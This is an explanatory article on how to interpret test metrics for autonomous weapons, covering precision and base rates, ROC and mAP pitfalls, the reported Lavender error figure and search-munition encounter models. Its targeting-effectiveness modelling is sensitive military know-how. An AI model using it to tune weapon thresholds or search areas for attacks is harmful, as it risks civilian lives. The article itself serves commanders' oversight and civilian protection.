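# Measuring the performance of autonomous weapon systems: what metrics a commander can rely on

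## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does a commander decide about it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) counts anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines among them. Nobody examines the particular object before one of these weapons strikes it, so whoever authorises the weapon's use has to judge beforehand how it will behave, using evidence that comes largely from tests.

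### Two definitions

The wording above follows US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. DefenseScoop (2023) described the January 2023 revision as the first major update. The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 text as the American definition in a draft dated November 2026.

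The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines nearly the same class of weapons by how they work. Under the definition in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a human activates the weapon, and information from the weapon's sensors then triggers the use of force. The weapon matches what it senses against a "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. According to a later ICRC position paper (2026), the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

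Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and Lundgren and Wood think the usual wording is far too broad. They argue that, read literally, it would cover a chatbot that picks out foreign users online and posts messages to them. They would keep it only as a base to which people add the details their purpose needs. A mine that explodes under anything heavy enough and a drone with a trained image classifier both qualify as autonomous, so someone reading test figures can't infer from the label how well a weapon tells one object from another.

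International talks have not filled that gap. The UN expert group on these weapons adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN preparatory committee. The report's description of lethal autonomous weapons is close to the American one, but the final text omits earlier references to predictability and reliability, as Human Rights Watch noted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November the states party to the underlying convention allowed two more years to develop an instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

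### Three weapons

A warship's close-in defence gun fires at missiles seconds before they would hit the ship. The crew has too little time to approve each shot, so the gun tracks and fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The ICRC lists these guns among the weapons already in use that fit its definition of an autonomous weapon or have modes that do. Under an earlier version of the directive, the Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons of this sort to defend crewed platforms against sudden or saturating attacks, but not to select humans as targets. The gun's task is comparatively easy to test because few other things over open sea resemble an incoming missile on radar.

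Loitering munitions are small aircraft with a warhead. They circle over an area until they find something to attack and then dive on it. Israel's Harpy has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Newer models reportedly rely on onboard AI. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly select and engage targets where jamming blocks radio control. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such claims are true. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report on Libya that the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

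A drone that guides itself only in the last stretch of its flight usually falls outside both definitions. A person flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition, and gave up control at the final dive. Its guidance could then pursue the selected target even if the data link failed. The ICRC says that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

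The boundary is thin, however, as a strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators steered a Russian drone to a gas station, and software on board then chose the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. Three civilians died. The evidence is recovered wreckage, including an Nvidia computer, and the assessments of Ukrainian commanders and specialists. Russia has not publicly confirmed the account. If it is right, the weapon was autonomous because it selected the target itself, even though people chose the place. A draft of the UN text, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), likewise counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

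### From search to strike

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to checking the result. Suppose a unit sends a camera-guided loitering munition against armoured vehicles in a marked area.

1. Search. The munition flies a pattern while its camera sweeps the ground. Trees and buildings hide part of the area, and jamming of satellite navigation can carry the aircraft outside it.
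2. Detect. Software marks a patch of the image as an object worth examining. A tank under netting may produce no detection at all, while a shadow or a pile of scrap may produce one.
3. Classify. The software compares the object with its target profile and gives it a label, usually with a score. A tractor seen from an unlucky angle can score well.
4. Identify. An armoured vehicle is a valid target only if it belongs to the enemy and the law still permits an attack on it. Both sides may drive the same model, and a camera may not reveal that the crew is surrendering. Where the weapon cannot tell, the commander has to choose an area in which every vehicle of that class is hostile.
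5. Decide. The engagement proper begins here: if the score exceeds a preset value, the decision threshold, and the object lies inside the permitted area, the munition attacks. A low threshold lets through more false targets, meaning objects that are not valid targets but that the weapon may mistake for one. A high threshold lets real targets go.
6. Hit. During the dive the vehicle may move, the warhead may fail, or a civilian may walk into the blast area. An operator's order to abort may arrive too late or not at all.
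7. Assess. Somebody has to find out what the munition struck. It has just destroyed its own camera, so without a second drone or a visit to the site a mistaken attack can go into the log as a success.

"Decide" is an imprecise word for the fifth step. The ICRC objects to saying that weapons make decisions, because a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

Many of these failures have causes outside the recognition software. The 2012 directive's list of causes, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and cyber attack. An enemy will also try to cause failures. The ICRC names hacking, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor or receiver) and deception among the dangers, and argues that they make autonomous weapons inherently less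 reliable in war than in peacetime. A test without a determined opponent is likely to overstate the weapon's reliability.

### Four outcomes of a classification

Testers measure the recognition steps by showing the system objects they have already identified and counting what it reports. Each object falls into one of four cells in a table.

| | The object is a real target | The object is not a target |
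|---|---|---|
| The system reports a target | True positive | False positive |
| The system reports no target | False negative | True negative |

In a weapon, a false positive can become an attack on a bus, and a false negative can leave a tank free to fire.

Four measures come from these counts. Detection probability, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real targets encountered that the system reports as targets. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets examined that the system reports as targets. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of reported targets that are real. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of objects examined that are real targets. Precision falls when real targets are rare because it uses both columns of the table, while detection probability and the false-positive rate each use only one.

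### What the commander decides

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although American officials often refer to such a rule. The US directive on these weapons requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Just Security notes has no formal or agreed definition. The legal duties still fall on people. The ICRC stresses that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination.

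Commanders have to make their decisions about an autonomous weapon early. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want for a time when they can no longer choose. A commander would likewise authorise actions in advance, after working with the system in simulation, exercises and trials. Devitt also argues that being morally responsible for an outcome depends partly on having been able to foresee it. Test figures therefore have moral as well as technical importance, because a commander whose figures are wrong, or describe a different situation, may not have been able to foresee the outcome.

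*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) starts from the practice Western armies call mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, sets the acceptable risk and the constraints, and trusts subordinates with the execution. Trust in a human subordinate depends on their competence at the assigned task, and the closest equivalent for a machine is evidence of how it performed at that task before.

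The commander chooses whether to use the weapon, against which targets, in what area, for how long and with what supervision. Forces are currently cautious about most of these choices. The ICRC reports that they generally use autonomous weapons only against plainly military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present or where barriers keep them out, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the major exception. The ICRC also sees a trend towards using autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of situations.

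Area and time interact. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the original approval lets the swarm hunt them one by one, and every further minute or kilometre of hunting brings it into contact with objects that nobody considered at launch.

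How much an operator supervises the weapon is also a choice, and the hardware doesn't always determine it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to complete a whole mission while an operator watches, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each target. Performance figures for the drone alone don't measure how the drone and operator perform together.

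Refusing to use a weapon also carries risk. In a 28 September memorandum on drone defences, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

### Who produces the figures

The manufacturer is the first to measure a weapon's performance. Its engineers want to know whether the weapon works and meets the contract's requirements. Its sales staff want to win the contract, and according to Just Security, contractors will describe their products in whatever terms will win it.

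Developmental testers work for the buyer or alongside the maker while the design can still change. They look for faults and check the weapon against its specifications, often holding conditions steady so they can trace a failure to its cause. In an operational test, representative users operate the weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat, to find out whether an ordinary unit can do its job with it. Directive 3000.09 has its own testing requirements. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names the Pentagon's portfolio office for unmanned systems as the American body for developmental testing and Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare as the one for operational testing.

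Legal reviewers ask whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances, as Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to do. They mostly need other people's measurements to answer this. They may also have little time, because Hegseth's memorandum calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information.

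The same memorandum requires approving officials to reuse test results that another service or agency has already accepted, where commanders face the same threat. This saves months, but it also means that a commander may receive a figure that another organization measured elsewhere, and will need to know the conditions it was measured under: the terrain, weather, sensor angle, targets, bystanders and countermeasures.

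The commander also needs to know whether the number is a component measure or a mission measure. A component measure describes how well one part of the weapon works, such as how accurately the classifier labels objects. A mission measure describes whether the weapon, once sent out, hit the right targets and nothing else. One mission measure is the false target attack rate, the expected number of attacks on false targets per square kilometre searched, which depends on what is on the ground as well as on the classifier.

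A mission can go badly even when the weapon's components score well, and sometimes it goes well when they score poorly. A classifier may mistake a tractor for a tank, but a supervisor can prevent harm by cancelling the attack. An interceptor may destroy the right drone over a town, but the debris, a danger that Lundgren and Wood mention, may kill someone below. If the developers of the drone in Zaporizhzhia had trained its software to find propane tanks, a test of the classifier would have counted the gas station as a true positive.

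## How many of the objects it attacks will be real targets?

Precision measures the share of attacked objects that are real targets, as long as the weapon attacks everything it reports as a target. But a test cannot establish precision in advance, because precision depends on how common real targets are where the commander sends the weapon. Testers more often report detection probability and the false-positive rate, and developers of image software also report accuracy, ROC curves and mean average precision. A weapon can score very well on all of these even if most of the objects it would attack are not real targets.

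### The scores in a test report

The simpler scores all come from the same four counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all objects | What share of all objects did the system label correctly? |
| Detection probability | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the real targets did it report? |
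| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of the non-targets did it wrongly report? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the objects it reported were real targets? |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | What share of the objects it passed over were really not targets? |

Accuracy is the easiest of these metrics to understand and the least useful for a weapon. It combines missed targets and false detections into a single error count, and where non-targets far outnumber targets, it mostly reflects how many non-targets the system left alone. On a road where one vehicle in 200 is military, a broken sensor that never reports anything is 99.5% accurate.

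### Developers and operators

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) shows how the scores can conflict, using an imaginary scanner that looks for explosives in air cargo. The scanner examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain a threat. It raises an alarm on 90 of the 100 threats and on 500 of the 10,000 harmless items, so its detection probability is 0.90 and its false-positive rate is 0.05. A developer might be pleased with both scores, but only 90 of the scanner's 590 alarms are real, so its precision is 0.15.

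Cazares describes this as a difference between how developers and operators see the same machine. Developers know which objects are real targets and want to know how many the machine detected, while operators see only the alarms and want to know how many are correct. The operator of this scanner can trust it when it passes over an item, since 9,500 of the 9,510 items it passed over are harmless, but can't trust its alarms. Accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the scanner's accuracy is 95%, and one that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

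Operators who hear too many false alarms start to ignore alarms. Cazares cites a *New York Times* report on an American warship off Bahrain in 1987, where somebody had turned off the radar-warning system's audible alarm because the beeping bothered him. The operator was looking away when the system flashed a warning of an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's attack killed 37 sailors.

In the cargo hall, somebody has to do a manual search for each of the 500 false alarms. An autonomous weapon can attack without an operator acting on the alarm. If a munition with the same scores attacked everything it reported, it would make more than five wrong attacks for every right one.

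Low precision often just reflects how rare the threats are, so Cazares does not think it proves a system is bad. She recommends keeping a low-precision scanner to cue a second, better one. She also declines to call a detection probability of 0.90 good or bad in general, because that depends on how serious a missed threat and a false alarm would each be.

Writers also use the names of these scores inconsistently. According to Cazares, defence documents sometimes use "false alarm rate", "probability of false alarm" and even "positive predictive value" interchangeably. Legal writing has the same problem. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) first defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which non-targets are classified as targets, but a later example uses the same phrase for the share of people classified as targets who are not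 targets. For Cazares's scanner, those two figures are 5% and 85%. Anyone who receives an error rate therefore needs to know what the testers divided the errors by.

### Why rare targets lower precision

Precision follows from three numbers: the detection probability D, the false-positive rate F and the prevalence p. Out of every N objects, N × p are real targets and the system reports a share D of them. The other N × (1 − p) are non-targets and the system reports a share F of those. Dividing the correct reports by all the reports gives

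precision = (D × p) / (D × p + F × (1 − p)).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The prevalence is the probability that an object is a target before the system examines it, and the precision is that probability after the system reports it as a target.

A hypothetical classifier has a detection probability of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. A commander could use it against a column of 100 vehicles, 80 of them military, or on a public road where one vehicle in 200 is military.

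| | Military column | Public road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles examined | 100 | 20,000 |
| Military vehicles among them | 80 | 100 |
| Military vehicles reported | 76 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles reported (expected) | 0.4 | 398 |
| Precision | 99.5% | about 19% |
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 98% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. On the road, its accuracy is higher but its precision is much lower. About four in five of the vehicles it reports as targets there are civilian.

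The reason is easier to see using odds. Dividing D by F gives 47.5, so a report from this classifier multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 47.5. In the column, those odds rise from 4 to 1 to 190 to 1. On the road, they start at 1 to 199 and rise only to about 1 to 4.

Raising the detection probability would hardly help on the road. Even if the classifier found every military vehicle, precision would rise only to 20%. According to the formula, to reach 95% precision with D still at 0.95, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 4,000 (0.00025), an 80-fold reduction.

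The commander can also raise precision by changing the prevalence, the share of vehicles that are military. With the current classifier, precision reaches 95% once two in every seven vehicles are military. It may be much easier to reach that share by waiting until civilian traffic has stopped, or by closing a road, than to improve the software eightyfold. The statistics therefore support the existing practice, which the ICRC describes, of using autonomous weapons mostly where civilians are absent.

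Nobody knows the exact prevalence in advance. Cazares suggests making rough estimates from historical records or intelligence, and warns that they vary with time and place. She also points out that an efficient way to test is to use equal numbers of threats and harmless items, measure D and F, and then calculate precision for the prevalence expected in operations. Skipping that last step could mislead readers. The invented classifier would have a precision of 98% in a half-and-half test, and a report could accurately state that figure even though it doesn't apply to the road.

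The calculation assumes that D and F stay the same outside the test. If civilian vehicles on the road look more like military ones than the civilian vehicles in the test did, precision will be below 19%.

### Moving the decision threshold

Someone has to choose the decision threshold. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, describes this choice for facial recognition software, which produces only a probability that two images show the same person. Where to set the threshold depends, among other things, on whether a person is supervising the system and how sensitive the setting is.

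The table below shows how missed targets trade off against false ones for the invented classifier on the public road. It assumes that the scores of military and civilian vehicles follow bell curves of the same width. Real scores may not, especially at the extremes.

| Threshold | Military vehicles reported, of 100 | Civilian vehicles reported, of 19,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | about 1,690 | 5.5% |
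| As in the example | 95 | 398 | 19% |
| High | 80 | about 43 | 65% |
| Very high | 53 | about 3 | 95% |

So the commander could have 95% precision on the road without any new software, but the system would miss nearly half of the military vehicles. Wolf gives a similar example with people. A system that reports only people who show every feature on a list associated with militants might be right 99% of the time, yet miss half of the militants because they lack one of the features. Reporting people who show at least 90% of the features would catch more militants, but also more civilians.

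The table could also mislead, because this classifier can detect 99% of military vehicles or keep its false-positive rate below 1 in 5,000, but it cannot do both at once. Cazares insists that detection probability and the false-positive rate make sense only together. A commander needs both figures measured at the threshold the weapon will use.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off a classifier offers between finding targets and reporting non-targets as targets. Testers lower the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom and plot the detection probability against the false-positive rate at each setting. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply at the left, which means that the classifier finds most targets before it reports many non-targets.

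Developers often summarize the curve by the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It is a reasonable way to compare two designs early on because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the prevalence.

For the same reason, the area under the ROC curve is a poor guide to what a weapon will attack. The invented classifier has an area of about 0.996 if the bell-curve assumption holds, yet four-fifths of its reports on the road are wrong. The area averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from zero to 100%, but only rates of around 1 in 4,000 or lower would be useful on that road. Those rates take up 0.025% of the graph's width. A classifier that detected no targets at those rates could still have an area of 0.9997.

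### Mean average precision

An image detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as "tank", and a score. Testers count a box as correct if it overlaps closely enough with a box that a person drew around a real object of that class. They usually measure the overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require a result of at least 0.5. If the detector draws two boxes around one tank, they count the extra box as a false positive.

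The testers then rank the boxes for one class by score and work down the list, recalculating precision and detection probability as they go. Plotting precision against detection probability gives a precision-recall curve. Average precision (AP) is the area under this curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all K classes:

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + APₖ) / K.

Suppose the test images contain two tanks and the detector draws three boxes. The box with the highest score is correct, the second is wrong and the third is correct. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one tank and 2/3 when it has found both, so by the simplest method the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83. Now suppose the detector also draws a hundred false boxes with lower scores. The average precision remains 0.83, because the detector had already found both tanks. But if a weapon's threshold were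 low enough to accept all those boxes, 101 of the 103 objects it attacked would be false targets.

Mean average precision therefore measures how well the detector ranks correct, well-positioned boxes above wrong ones, averaged over thresholds and classes. It is not the precision of a weapon, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of attacks will be correct, or even that at least 60% will be. The score also depends on the test images. Images of empty terrain can add only false boxes, so a test set in which every image contains a vehicle will overstate the performance of a detector that will spend most of its flight over fields.

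### Counting false alarms over open ground

The false-positive rate is meaningful for the vehicles on the road because they are separate, countable objects. It loses its meaning in open terrain, which has no such units.

Cazares explains this with a sensor that travels ahead of a convoy and looks for buried bombs. A false positive is simply an alarm where there is no bomb. A true negative is a place with no bomb and no alarm, but there is no natural way to count such places. Testers can cut the road into sections, but they have to choose the length. If the sensor gives ten false alarms on a kilometre of road, the false-positive rate is about 10% with ten-metre sections, 1% with one-metre sections and 0.01% with one-centimetre sections.

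The same thing can happen with a drone's camera. Its software may examine thousands of patches in every frame, nearly all of them grass. A manufacturer that counts each patch of grass as a non-target can report a very low false-positive rate for a system that raises a false alarm every few minutes.

Cazares recommends counting false alarms per unit of time, area or distance instead, whichever suits the mission. The false target attack rate counts attacks on false targets in the same way. Comparisons between systems depend on the unit used. If two drones each raise one false alarm an hour, but one sweeps 10 square kilometres in that time and the other sweeps 50, the first raises five times as many per square kilometre. The rates also depend on the terrain where the testers measured them, since farmland, with its sheds and tractors, contains more objects shaped like vehicles than desert does.

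Without true negatives, accuracy, negative predictive value and the ordinary ROC curve are undefined too. Testers can still calculate detection probability and precision from the real targets and the alarms. *Receiver-Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves to Assess Advanced Detection and Classification Technology*, a 2021 conference abstract by Cazares, explains that safety, logistics and cost make a textbook ROC curve hard to construct in field tests of sensors that search for unexploded munitions, but that testers can still draw something like one with careful planning and a few key assumptions.

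Many weapons first detect objects and then classify them. The classifier's false-positive rate covers only the objects that the detector passes to it, so the commander also needs to know how many non-targets the detector passes on per square kilometre.

### Which mistakes?

The scores so far don't distinguish between types of non-target. A test might include 1,000 vehicles: 400 tanks of one enemy model, 400 of another, 150 civilian trucks and 50 ambulances. Two classifiers each make 40 mistakes, so both are 96% accurate. The first only confuses the two tank models with each other, while the second labels 20 trucks and 20 ambulances as tanks.

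If both tank models are valid targets, the classifier that confuses them would never cause a wrong attack, but the other classifier would attack 40% of the ambulances it encountered. Even precision doesn't reveal this problem, because 800 of the 840 vehicles the second classifier reports as tanks really are tanks, or 95%. Its false-positive rate of 20% looks more worrying, but still understates the danger to ambulances because it averages their 40% rate with a 13% rate for trucks.

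Confusing two tank models is harmless only if both belong to the enemy. If the commander's own army uses one of them, those 40 mistakes become the most serious in the table for nearby troops. Which classes matter depends on who is on the battlefield, so a commander cannot leave the grouping entirely to the developer.

Mean average precision can hide the same problem. A detector with an average precision of 0.9 for tanks and 0.3 for ambulances scores 0.6 overall, and so does one with the two figures reversed. The overall score doesn't show what either detector mistook the ambulances for.

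The full confusion matrix would help. It is a table with a row for each kind of object and a column for each label the system can give, so it shows which objects the system mislabels and what it mislabels them as. It also shows what the test left out. If the test included no ambulances, the matrix has no row for them, and nobody has measured how often the weapon would attack one. Deciding how many mistaken attacks on trucks would be as bad as one on an ambulance takes moral and legal judgment, which the matrix doesn't provide.

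### An assumed minimum of 88%

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes a synthetic scenario in which an autonomous weapon faces an approaching enemy armoured formation. It sets the "minimum deployable" accuracy of the weapon's classifier at 88%. Akay, Tolley and Abbass state that they assumed this figure for the concept. No experiment supports it, so it is not a standard, although it looks like one. Their paper is about how a simulation should weigh ethical considerations such as proportionality against protecting one's own force.

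The scenario also gives a precision of 85% and a detection probability of 75% for targets, and 95% and 92% for non-targets. If these figures describe one classifier that sorts objects into two groups, its false-positive rate is 8%, and Bayes' rule gives the share of objects that must have been targets for each remaining figure to be correct. That share is about 38% for the target precision, 16% for the non-target precision, and 24% for an accuracy of exactly 88%, so the figures could not all have come from one set of test data.

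More importantly, an accuracy minimum would lead a commander to approve the weapon for the place where it would do the most harm. On the public road, where one vehicle in 200 is military, a classifier with these detection and false-positive rates would be 92% accurate and would pass, even though fewer than one in twenty of the vehicles it reported would be military. Against the column, where 80 of 100 vehicles are military, it would be only 78% accurate and would fail, even though 97% of its reports would be correct.

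### The 10% error reported for Lavender

One of the few error figures from an actual war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. Lavender is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because it proposes targets and people decide whether to attack them. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army used it knowing that it made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

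The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this account in its reply to the *Guardian*, denying that it uses artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Andersin considers the reports hard to verify, and Wolf uses them only as an illustration, without accepting that the army used the system as described. It is still worth working out what the 10% would mean if the officers were right.

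According to the +972 report, as reproduced on iSideWith, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred targets the system had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas. The army then authorised sweeping use of the system. Ynetnews also reported the random sampling and the 90% figure, though it may well have relied on the same officers.

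The sample included only people whom Lavender had already marked. The 90% is therefore a precision, despite the word "accuracy". If it held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. Nobody reported checking the people Lavender had left unmarked, so the number of militants it missed is unknown, as are its detection probability and its accuracy in the strict sense.

The false-positive rate would be much lower. The +972 report, as Wolf quotes it, describes a system that analysed information on most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents and gave almost every one of them a rating. If 3,700 were marked wrongly, that is roughly 0.16% of the people who were not militants. An army could truthfully report that its system wrongly marked fewer than two in every thousand of these people, even though one in ten names on its list would be wrong.

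The 10% error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The IDF told the *Guardian* that a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, is a lawful target. The checkers reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which may be a looser standard, and Abraham reports that the system occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. If the checkers counted some of those people as correct, fewer than 90% of the names were lawful targets. The checkers presumably worked from intelligence files, so they would have missed any mistake in the files that also appeared in Lavender's data.

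Wolf describes a reported rating from 1 to 100, with anyone above a set threshold becoming a proposed target. The 90% applies to the threshold in use when the sample was drawn. Lowering the threshold would add people with lower ratings, and the share of correct names would normally fall.

Finally, a strike can hit the wrong person or place even when the name on the list is correct. Wolf separates classifying a person as a target from identifying and locating that person later, and each step can go wrong independently. NATO made the second kind of mistake when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, having taken it for a different building. In Gaza, according to the copy of the +972 report on Green Social Thought, the army struck houses on several occasions when the target was not inside, and software miscounted the non-combatants in each household. Checking a sample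 of names would not have revealed any of these errors. The 10% error rate for names is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of the error rate for strikes, unless analysts removed many of the wrong names or commanders attacked the people with the highest ratings first.

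## What do per-object error rates mean for a whole mission?

A false-positive rate is the probability that a weapon will mistake a single non-target for a target. A loitering munition may examine hundreds of non-targets in one flight, and if it attacks one, it destroys itself. The longer it searches, the more likely it is to attack the wrong object and be lost before it reaches the real target. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (2002), Jacques, who taught at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, calculated how fast this risk grows for small munitions that search an area on their own and attack once.

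### The chain of probabilities

Jacques begins with one munition and one target somewhere in the search area. Four things have to happen for the mission to succeed, and he multiplies their probabilities:

P(success) = P(encounter) × P(clear view) × P(report) × P(kill).

The munition must fly over the target, have a clear line of sight to it, correctly report it as a target and destroy it. Each step has a probability that assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Jacques combines the probabilities of a clear line of sight and a correct report, so "report probability" below already allows for targets hidden by trees or buildings. The kill probability covers guidance, hitting the target and the warhead's effect.

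A mission's success probability is the product of the probabilities for each step, so it can be mediocre when every component is good. If the report and kill probabilities are both 0.8, the mission can succeed at most 64% of the time, even if the munition always reaches the target.

Testers can measure reporting by carrying the sensor over known objects on an aircraft that never releases the weapon, and they can measure killing separately by firing warheads at sample targets. The encounter probability is harder to establish because it depends on the size of the search area, where the target is likely to be, and whether the munition has already attacked something else.

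### The false target attack rate

Jacques measures the danger of attacking something else with the false target attack rate, α:

α = η × q.

Here η is the number of confusable objects (those that resemble targets) per square kilometre, and q is the chance that the weapon attacks one when it meets it. In effect, q is a false-positive rate for these objects.

The first factor, η, depends on the search area, not the weapon. Jacques points out that searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will have a much lower false target attack rate than searching for a command van near a highway intersection. Tests can supply q, but someone has to estimate η again for each area and kind of target.

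Suppose a weapon attacks one in 50 of the confusable objects it meets. Then α is 0.01 in a desert with one such object every two square kilometres and 0.1 in farmland with five per square kilometre, so the weapon is ten times as dangerous to bystanders per square kilometre in the farmland as in the desert.

Jacques also calculates α separately for each type of object and adds up the results, so a commander can see how much of the total comes from civilian vehicles.

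### The chance of reaching the target

The encounter probability follows from α and the area searched, A, in four steps.

1. While searching x square kilometres, the munition meets on average αx false targets that it would attack. If they lie scattered at random, the actual number follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random events with a known average rate. The chance of meeting none is e^(−αx).
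2. Jacques assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. The chance that it lies in a thin strip of size dx is therefore dx/A.
3. The munition encounters the target in that strip only if it has attacked nothing on the way there. The chance of both is e^(−αx) × dx/A.
4. Adding up all the strips from the start of the search to the end gives

P(encounter) = (1/A) ∫₀ᴬ e^(−αx) dx = (1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA).

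If the area is 50 square kilometres and α is 0.01, αA is 0.5 and the encounter probability is 0.393 / 0.5, or 79%. Multiplying this by the probabilities of the report and the kill, each 0.8, gives a 50% chance of success.

The next table repeats this for three values of α. Its fourth row uses a formula from *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005). Every flight ends in an attack on the target, an attack on a false target or no attack, so the chance of a false attack is 1 minus the chances of the other two outcomes.

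| A = 50 km², report and kill probabilities 0.8 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of false targets it would attack in the whole area | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Munition encounters the target | 98% | 79% | 20% |
| Mission succeeds | 62% | 50% | 13% |
| Munition attacks a false target, if the target is there | 3% | 25% | 84% |
| Munition attacks a false target, if no target is there | 5% | 39% | 99% |

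The weapon that makes one mistake in 50 succeeds in half of its missions in the desert and about one in eight in the farmland. In the farmland it nearly always attacks something, but in five missions out of six it attacks the wrong thing.

The last row applies when the intelligence is wrong. With no real target to end the search early, the munition continues until it has covered the whole area or attacked a false target. Often the commander won't know whether the target is there. If there is a 50% chance that it is, then at an α of 0.01 the munition has a 31% chance of attacking the target and a 32% chance of attacking something else.

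A better sensor may not help much. Raising the report probability from 0.8 to 0.9 improves success from 50% to 57% in the desert, but only from 13% to 14% in the farmland, where the munition rarely reaches the target.

Success is less sensitive to α when there are many valid targets, because the munition is likely to meet one early. Jacques works out a case with an average of one target per ten square kilometres, for which his formula gives success rates of 70% and 36% at the two higher values of α. Prevalence affects precision in the same way, and the same limit applies here, since 56% of the munitions would still attack a false target at an α of 0.1.

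### Area and time

In the formula, α and A appear only as a product. A munition searching five square kilometres of the farmland therefore does as well as one searching 50 square kilometres of desert, as long as the target is inside the smaller area.

On the day of a mission, a commander can choose how much ground a weapon searches but can't improve its recognition software. The area searched is the width of the strip the sensor sees, multiplied by the weapon's speed and the search time. A munition that searches five square kilometres a minute, a rate Kish used in a hypothetical example, covers 50 square kilometres in ten minutes. Limiting flight time therefore also limits false attacks, because the weapon searches less ground.

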